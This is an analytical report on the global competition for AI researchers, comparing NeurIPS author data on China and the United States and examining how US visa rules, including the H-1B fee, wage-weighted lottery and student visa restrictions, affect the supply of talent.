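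The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, was the first to trace these careers. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff drew a random sample of papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. The sample included 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. Staff recorded each author's first degree, graduate school and current institution, which for students meant their university. NeurIPS accepts about a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives, so MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of the field.

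In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Most of the MacroPolo shares below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

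| Share of authors | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | The Economist, 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | – | 12% | – | 13% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 58% | 68% | 57% | 69% |

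The two estimates for 2022 differ by up to four points, so a trend should start and end in the same series.

For a random sample of size n, the margin of error on a share is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

This gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for 867 authors and about 7 for 186 papers. MacroPolo uses the larger figure, which is the safer choice because co-authors often work in the same laboratory. Calculated the same way, The Economist's margin is 4 points for each share, so China's five-point lead in its sample could be chance. The Carnegie Endowment found a seven-point lead in a much larger group. But *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that Carnegie's data come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission platform. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles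 more completely, the results would be biased however large the sample. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar results, so China's lead is probably real.

### A smaller share of a growing field

NeurIPS has grown so quickly that a country's share of authors can fall while their number rises. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 4.7 authors per paper, which implies about 12,450 authors for the whole conference. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the Carnegie Endowment's shares to one decimal place, and they translate into these rough numbers:

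| Authors working in | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.4% of 12,450 ≈ 5,800 | 34.2% of 25,677 ≈ 8,800 |
| China | 27.1% of 12,450 ≈ 3,400 | 40.6% of 25,677 ≈ 10,400 |

The American group grew by about half and the Chinese group tripled. The 2022 total counts people with several papers more than once, so the true growth may be somewhat larger. Either way, the United States lost share mainly because China added researchers faster.

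Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the net flow of AI researchers and developers to the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. The report describes this as a fall in the number moving to the country, but net flow also depends on how many leave. The net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These seem to be monthly averages, in which case the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 310.

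A net flow can fall much more sharply than arrivals do. Suppose 1,000 people arrive and 675 leave, a gain of 325. If arrivals then fall by 15% to 850 and departures rise by 22% to 824, the gain falls by 92% to 26. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which counts moves by people with doctorates in all fields, found a 19% fall in a year. The American slowdown is probably real, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how much arrivals fell. The AI Index data also leave out talent in China, so they cannot be used to tell which country has the most researchers.

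The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are close to the number of authors who now work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they seem to describe moves over whole careers, some of them decades old, rather than migration in 2025.

### How many stay after a doctorate

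*A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that nine in ten Chinese researchers who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. The data end in 2018, before relations between the two countries became much worse.

In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked for signs of a later exodus by checking where the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions now worked. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Because the group is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

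Even a low rate of return can matter a great deal to a rival if the right people return. The ten who left for China included some very influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang's result applies to people who had already settled in the United States by 2019. The Economist found more movement among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from any foreign country. The share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two results are compatible if recent graduates return more often than established professors, or if graduates of European and Asian universities return more often than graduates of American ones.

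ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey in which Chinese science and engineering students in the United States were about evenly split between planning to stay and planning to return, and contrasts this with a stay rate of 87% a decade earlier. The comparison is weak because the survey asked about plans, while the earlier figure measures how many students stayed, and many who intend to go home find a job first.

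### Whom conference data miss

NeurIPS data cover only people who publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly keep their best methods secret, so an engineer who works on a frontier model may not have published for years. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release open-weight models have less reason to keep their methods secret. The Economist raises both points about its own figures. These points imply that NeurIPS data understate American talent, though nobody knows by how much. The Carnegie Endowment ranked Google first among institutions for 2022 and Peking University first for 2025, but some of that change may come from Google publishing less.

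Staff lists give partial evidence of how much American AI relies on Chinese talent, and their figures differ. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025 had earned their first degree in China. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory that year, half its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. Only 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree of any kind from China, but the credits include marketing and design staff.

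The country where a researcher earned a first degree is also a rough proxy for nationality. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because she earned her first degree at Princeton. A Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen years ago would still count as Chinese. Classifying researchers by where they work is similarly difficult, since MacroPolo records a Tencent employee in California as working in the United States but for a company headquartered in China.

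LinkedIn, one of MacroPolo's main sources, closed its last Chinese app in 2023. People who return to China may stop updating their profiles and still appear to be abroad. Checking personal and university websites reduces this error, more reliably for professors than for company staff.

Total numbers depend even more on definitions. The AI Index counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Digital Science, a data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Both American totals may be correct under their own definitions. The Economist adds that 47% of the Chinese researchers in the company's data are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Excluding students would reduce China's total from 3.6 times the American one to about 2.8 times.

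### The people who built DeepSeek's models

Because DeepSeek names individual authors in its technical papers, outsiders can study the staff of at least one leading Chinese laboratory. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 authors credited on seven papers, the latest on V4. It found career records for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

This is strong evidence that researchers without foreign training can help build models close to the frontier. It does not support the broader claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. Almost half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had some affiliation abroad, as did Moonshot's founder. The Economist makes a narrower claim, that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 held a foreign degree. This could well be true, since an affiliation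 can be a visit or an internship. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found in 2025 that 63% of the DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

In the 2026 data, 80 authors have had an American affiliation, and they are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations. Most now work in China. The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions are training researchers who then leave. But people enter this dataset by writing a paper with a Chinese company, so it was bound to contain many who had returned to China. The finding that 70% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China therefore doesn't measure how many Chinese graduates of American universities return. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide to that, because they chose the researchers before knowing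 where those researchers would go.

### Immigrant founders and foreign students

The Institute for Progress's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on that year's Forbes list of 50 promising AI start-ups, or 60%, had at least one founder born abroad. Earlier studies of the same list gave 66% for 2019 and 65% for 2023. A single company accounts for more than two percentage points, so the decline is too small to be meaningful. Anderson's *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (2026), which looked beyond AI, found that 455 of 775 private start-ups worth $1 billion or more, or 59%, had immigrant founders.

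The words "at least one" make these shares look large. If a quarter of all founders were immigrants and every company had three founders chosen at random, the share of companies with an immigrant founder would be

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Anthropic counts as an immigrant-founded company because one of its seven founders, Jack Clark, was born in Britain. But by Anderson's count, 55% of the immigrant-founded companies, or about a third of all 775 companies, had no American-born founder.

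Anderson argues that few of these companies would exist in the United States if their immigrant founders had been kept out. Both organisations favour more open immigration. The argument seems likely to hold for companies founded only by immigrants, but is much less certain for Anthropic. Some of the founders also arrived as children or refugees, so their entry did not depend on the rules for students and skilled workers. Of the billion-dollar companies, 24% have a founder who came as an international student.

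According to Anderson's tabulation of federal data, international students made up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities in 2023, and 75% in electrical and computer engineering, including master's students. The foreign share of new doctorates is lower. People on temporary visas earned roughly 60% of computer science doctorates in the early 2020s, and the share would be higher if it included foreign-born students who already had permanent residence.

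### Does China have enough researchers of its own?

China almost certainly has enough researchers to build frontier models. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to ifeng (凤凰网). A frontier model takes a few hundred people, judging by DeepSeek's 356 authors and GPT-5's 483 contributors, and roughly 10,000 NeurIPS authors work in China. A general shortage of researchers is therefore unlikely to explain why Chinese models trail American ones by several months. China's shortage of AI accelerators is a better explanation.

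It is harder to say whether the United States still attracts the very best researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) studied all 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS in 2022, roughly the top 2% of the field, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. Those data are four years old, and China's share of all NeurIPS authors has grown a lot since then.

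Newer figures from the Carnegie Endowment show that among authors working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four points between 2022 and 2025. This is weak evidence of America's appeal, because the Chinese share of all authors rose by 11 points over the same period. American employers would have hired more Chinese researchers even if the country had become less attractive. The proportion of Chinese-educated authors who work outside China fell from 43% to 31%.

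IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that China has had little success in attracting foreigners, despite special visas and research grants. The Carnegie Endowment's shares imply that at least 95% of the authors working in China took their first degree there, compared with about a third for the United States. Those who took a first degree in China and work there make up 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39% of all authors, out of the 41% who work there. For the United States the figures are 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 12%, out of 34%.

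Recruiting researchers from abroad has been an advantage for the United States because its employers can choose from the graduates of every country. But a halt in migration would harm the United States far more than China, at least until American universities had trained replacements. International students currently fill most of the graduate places in the relevant fields.

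## What visa rules do to the supply of talent

A foreign student who wants a career in American AI usually needs a student visa, then temporary permission to work, then permanent residence. Since 2025 the Trump administration has made student and work visas harder to get. Its best-known measure is a $100,000 fee for H-1B workers, which courts have blocked. The fee did not apply to most graduates of American universities.

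### From student visa to permanent residence

Student visas have no annual limit. After graduating, a student can work for 12 months under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and another 24 months if the degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Most then need an H-1B visa, which lasts up to six years. Congress allows most employers a combined 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for holders of American advanced degrees (Sorokin (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Universities and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt from this cap and can apply at any time.

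Companies register candidates in March for jobs that start in October, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery if there are too many. A science graduate with three years of OPT can usually enter three lotteries. If the chance is 30% each time, the chance of winning at least once is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Researchers with outstanding records can avoid the lottery by applying for an O-1 visa, which has no cap.

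The longest wait is for permanent residence. The law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them, or 9,800. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours more immigration, counted about 1.1 million Indians in the queue in 2023. Clearing that queue at 9,800 a year would take more than a century, though Indians also receive green cards that other countries leave unused. In December 2025 the State Department was accepting applicants with advanced degrees who had joined the queue by about May 2013 if they were from India, or by about June 2021 if they were from China.

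H-1B holders with an approved petition for residence can renew beyond six years and stay while they wait in the queue. But the wait makes changing jobs riskier, because a new employer usually has to repeat much of the paperwork. An Indian engineer at a large company may hesitate for years before joining or founding a start-up.

### Who had to pay the $100,000 fee

President Trump proclaimed the fee on 19 September 2025, to take effect two days later and last for twelve months. Employers, who had until then paid between $960 and $7,595 in government fees for each petition, also had to pay the new fee. It applied mainly to new petitions for workers who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa. It also applied to workers already in the country if the employer requested that they collect the visa abroad, or if USCIS found them ineligible to change status without leaving.

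Foreign students who moved from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country were exempt from the fee, as were people who already held valid H-1B visas. The Secretary of Homeland Security could waive the fee for a person, a company or an industry in the national interest. Universities are exempt from the H-1B cap but were not exempt from the fee.

An AI company could therefore hire a Stanford graduate on OPT without paying the fee, but would have to pay $100,000 to hire a graduate living in Zurich. Spread over six years, the fee is about $17,000 a year, which a frontier developer can easily afford. For a university, the full fee is more than many postdoctoral researchers earn in a year. Only 85 employers had paid it by 15 February 2026, according to a government filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. That count excludes employers who gave up on a candidate because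 of the fee.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell upheld it as a use of the president's broad power over entry to the country, as Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit* (2026) reports. In June 2026 Judge Sorokin sided with twenty states, holding that the fee was an unconstitutional tax, and set aside the policies that put it into effect. An appeals court refused to suspend his ruling and will probably not decide the case until 2027, according to Miller Mayer's *First Circuit Denies Stay in $100,000 H-1B Fee Case*.

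On 18 September 2026, Trump nevertheless extended the fee until 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using H-1Bs (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026)). Twelve days later, a judge in California blocked the agencies from collecting the fee under either proclamation until they consult the public, according to Justice Action Center's *GFN v. Noem H-1B Visas*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

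A less noticed proposal from August 2026 would matter more to AI companies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people with American advanced degrees. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, they would pay almost $8.8 billion a year. The department bases the fee on its power to recover the costs of the immigration system, not on the president's power over entry, so the rulings against the proclamation do not automatically block it. Large AI companies would probably pay, but a start-up with ten employees might not, and it could no longer avoid the fee by hiring from an American university.

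### A lottery that favours higher pay

A rule that took effect on 27 February 2026 gives candidates at higher wage levels better odds in the H-1B visa lottery (EB5 Insights, *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Labor divides pay for each occupation and area into four levels. Candidates now get one entry in the draw at the lowest level and four at the highest (Barnes & Thornburg, *Weighted Odds FY2027's High-Stakes H-1B Lottery*).

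The government used earlier registrations to forecast that the chance of selection would be about 15% at the lowest wage level and 61% at the highest, compared with 30% in a random draw. A graduate who entered three lotteries would have a 39% chance of selection at the lowest level and 94% at the highest. Frontier developers gain because they pay well above the usual rate, while start-ups that pay partly in shares lose because the levels depend on wages. The levels are also set separately for each occupation, so a technician who is well paid for that job can have better odds than a young engineer who earns more.

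Employers submitted 211,600 eligible H-1B registrations in March 2026 for jobs starting that October, 38.5% fewer than the 343,981 of a year earlier, the Miami Herald reports. Of the candidates selected, 71.5% had American advanced degrees and only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* (2026).

The fee and the weighting affected the same lottery, so these totals do not separate their effects. Registrations by large outsourcing companies reportedly fell by 92% (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026)). Both measures would strongly affect these companies, which bring many workers from India at relatively low wages. Total registrations had also fallen by 27% the year before, after USCIS acted against multiple entries for the same person and raised the registration charge from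 $10 to $215.

Employers still wanted far more than 85,000 visas. The cap was full again, so the fall in registrations changed who received visas more than how many people did. Sorokin's ruling came too late for companies that had not registered, because their next chance is in March 2027. If registrations recover then while the fee is still blocked, the fee probably caused much of the fall.

### Tighter rules for students

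In 2025 the government paused student visa interviews, began vetting applicants' social media accounts, and threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas (Palmer, 2025, *Open Doors Report*). A travel ban also kept out most students from countries such as Iran. That August the Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting students for no more than four years at a time, instead of for the length of their course. Most doctorates take longer than that, so most AI doctoral students would have to apply for an extension before finishing.

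The government may also change Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work after they graduate. USCIS director Joseph Edlow told senators in May 2025 that he wanted to end this work permission, and the government put a rule on practical training on its agenda that year. OPT is set by regulation, so the administration can rewrite it without Congress. Ending it would do more damage to AI companies than the $100,000 H-1B fee, because a student who graduated in May could not work until an H-1B began in October at the earliest, and would get at most one chance in the lottery.

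### How far foreign enrolment has fallen

Counts of foreign students for autumn 2025 differ widely. The Institute of International Education (IIE) surveyed more than 825 institutions for its *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025). Mwakilishi's *International Student Enrolment in US Falls as Graduate Numbers Drop* (2026) summarises data from the National Student Clearinghouse, which uses universities' own enrolment records. VnExpress' *US universities see just 1% drop in international student enrollment* gives figures from SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *U.S. International Student Arrivals Plummet* (2025) reports border records, and Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026) gives State Department visa figures.

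| Measure | Period | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student visas issued | 2025 | −23% | Alexander |
| Student visas issued to Chinese citizens | 2025 | −28% | Alexander |
| Student visas issued to Indian citizens | 2025 | −57% | Alexander |
| Arrivals on student visas | August 2025 | −19% | Poets&Quants for Undergrads |
| New enrolments | Autumn 2025 | −17% | IIE |
| Graduate enrolment | Autumn 2025 | −12% | IIE |
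| Graduate enrolment | Autumn 2025 | −5.9% | Mwakilishi |
| Master's students | October 2025 | −2% | VnExpress |
| Doctoral students | October 2025 | +2% | VnExpress |
| People on OPT | Autumn 2025 | +14% | IIE |
| All foreign students, including OPT | Autumn 2025 | −1% | IIE |

Measures of newcomers have fallen the most. Totals change more slowly because they also include people who arrived years ago. If a doctorate takes five years and the number of new doctoral students falls by 20% in one year, the total falls by only 4%, which earlier growth could easily hide. SEVIS counts taken early in the academic year may also miss foreign students whom universities have not yet recorded, according to a warning quoted by The PIE News.

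The number of active foreign students fell by 3.7%, or about 45,000, between February and May 2026, including a drop of 14,295 in Chinese students (NepYork's *U.S. International Student Population Drops by 45,000 Since February, SEVIS Data Shows*). Some students leave every spring, so a comparison with May 2025 would better show whether the decline is lasting.

Policy is only one cause. The number of Chinese students has been shrinking since the pandemic, partly because China has fewer people of college age, as Higher Ed Dive points out. In 2020 Trump also barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers because of the institutions they had been affiliated with. A weak market for junior programmers may have made an expensive American master's degree less attractive.

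These trends are too slow to explain India's 57% drop in visas in one year. More than 40% of Indians are under 25, and the number of Indian students in the United States rose by 23% in 2023–24. The interview pause and other new obstacles therefore probably caused much of the drop. Among institutions where new enrolment fell, 96% blamed concerns about visa applications and 68% blamed travel restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*. Universities have an interest in blaming visa policy, but the timing of the drop supports their explanation.

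### When fewer students means fewer AI researchers

Students who began a two-year master's course in autumn 2025 will graduate in 2027, so AI companies will start to notice a smaller class of engineers then. The number of people on OPT will fall more slowly, because OPT covers about three graduating classes at a time. If every class from 2027 on were 12% smaller, the total would be 4% lower in the first year, 8% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third.

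Research scientists take longer to train. Someone who started a doctorate in 2025 will finish around 2030 or 2031, although companies often take doctoral students as interns two or three years earlier. Because of these delays, the rise in Optional Practical Training (OPT) during 2025 reflects how many students came in 2022 and 2023 and doesn't measure how well the United States attracts them now.

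Frontier developers may be among the last employers affected by the decline. They hire few people and pay the most, so they can take people whom universities, start-ups and chip designers would otherwise have hired. The decline hurts universities because foreign graduate students do much of their research and later train the next generation. Ending OPT or charging $103,265 for each H-1B would affect employers much sooner, within one hiring season.

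### What the H-1B lottery reveals about companies

Companies that hire many foreign workers differ from others in size, growth and technology, so comparing the two groups reveals little about what the workers contributed. The lottery allows a fairer comparison. Suppose two companies each apply for four visas, and each application has a 50% chance, so each company would win two on average. If one wins three and the other wins one, the difference is due to luck. With enough companies for other differences to average out, economists can attribute later differences to the extra workers.

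*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) applied this method to the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, linking the results to tax and patent records. An extra H-1B raised a company's total employment by a moderate amount at most. Since the H-1B holder counts as one employee, the company must have employed fewer other people than it otherwise would have. The paper found no significant effect on patents, and some evidence that profits rose while average pay fell.

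*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2024) found more favourable effects. It linked the lottery of April 2007, when employers filed 123,480 petitions in two days, to Census Bureau records of companies and their workers. Winning companies grew more and were more likely to survive, especially small and highly productive ones. On balance, they did not employ fewer college-educated Americans, although some groups of existing workers did better than others.

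The largest gains appear among start-ups. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2022) found that start-ups with a larger share of their applications selected in the visa lottery raised more outside money and obtained more patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the chance of a stock market listing within five years by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of around 6.6%.

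The studies' results differ partly because they cover different companies. One more engineer can determine whether a start-up finishes its product, but hardly changes the number of patents at a company with thousands of employees. The lotteries that Doran and colleagues used included only petitions that arrived as the cap ran out, so the applicants may have been companies with less urgent needs. In the 2007 lottery, nearly every company that wanted a capped visa had to enter. Doran and colleagues also used tax records to count a company's other workers, some of whom may have been foreigners on other visas, whereas Mahajan and colleagues could identify workers born in the United States.

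A company that loses the lottery can sometimes still keep the worker, either by employing a graduate on OPT and trying again the next year or by employing the same person abroad. Glennon studied employment abroad in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, using data on American multinationals. When the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, companies that relied heavily on H-1Bs expanded abroad more than others did, mainly in China, India and Canada. She estimates that multinationals hire 0.4 people abroad for each visa they are refused, and that the most international of them hire 0.9. AI companies may respond more strongly, since programmers can use a distant data centre from almost any country.

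### Does the programme harm American workers?

Critics of the H-1B argue that employers use it to replace Americans with cheaper staff. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), which announced the fee, makes this argument and cites unemployment of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among computer engineering graduates. Young programmers were struggling, but these rates don't establish that the H-1B was the cause. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and AI was beginning to take over routine programming.

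Doran and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the White House's argument, since an employer whose profit rises but who adds few staff may well be replacing people. Lower average pay is weaker evidence because the average can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If a company with ten workers earning $120,000 each hires another at $90,000, its average falls to about $117,000.

Two findings count against the argument. Mahajan and colleagues found no net displacement of college-educated Americans at companies that won the visa lottery, and Glennon's estimate implies that when multinationals are refused visas, they move up to nine in ten of those jobs abroad. None of these studies covers the whole economy. A worker replaced at one company may find a job at another, and a start-up that grows after winning the lottery may take business from a rival that lost.

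The harm is most plausible at outsourcing companies, which compete on labour costs, and least plausible at frontier AI developers, which compete for scarce researchers. Weighting the lottery by wage addresses that difference directly, while a flat fee does so only roughly because it also keeps out well-paid people whom start-ups cannot afford to sponsor.

### Engineers who come to build factories

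Chip and battery plants also need foreign workers who come for weeks or months to install machines and train local staff. The H-1B suits them badly because of its lottery and fixed October start. A manufacturer can transfer its own experienced employees on an L-1 visa, but many installers work for small suppliers with no American branch. They usually come on a B-1 business visa or under the visa waiver programme, which allows stays of up to 90 days. Both let them install equipment their company has sold, but not do ordinary building work.

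That boundary was at issue on 4 September 2025, when immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. They detained 475 people, including 317 South Koreans. A chartered plane took most of the Koreans home a week later, and Hyundai expected the plant to open at least two to three months late. The raid caused anger in South Korea, whose government had just promised to invest $350 billion in the United States.

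At talks on 30 September, American officials confirmed that Koreans could install, service and repair equipment on a B-1 visa or a visa waiver. They later set up a desk at the embassy in Seoul for companies that invest in the United States. The talks clarified existing rules but did not create a new visa. Versions of a bill to reserve 15,000 visas a year for skilled Koreans have been before Congress for more than a decade.

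The plant in Georgia makes batteries, but Samsung's fab in Texas and SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana also need Korean specialists. TSMC needed Taiwanese technicians in Arizona, and unions there asked Congress in 2023 to block their visas. Trump said in November 2025 that foreign companies would have to bring experts to teach Americans to make chips. A delay in admitting a few hundred installers can hold up a fab within weeks, while enrolling fewer doctoral students will take years to affect AI research.
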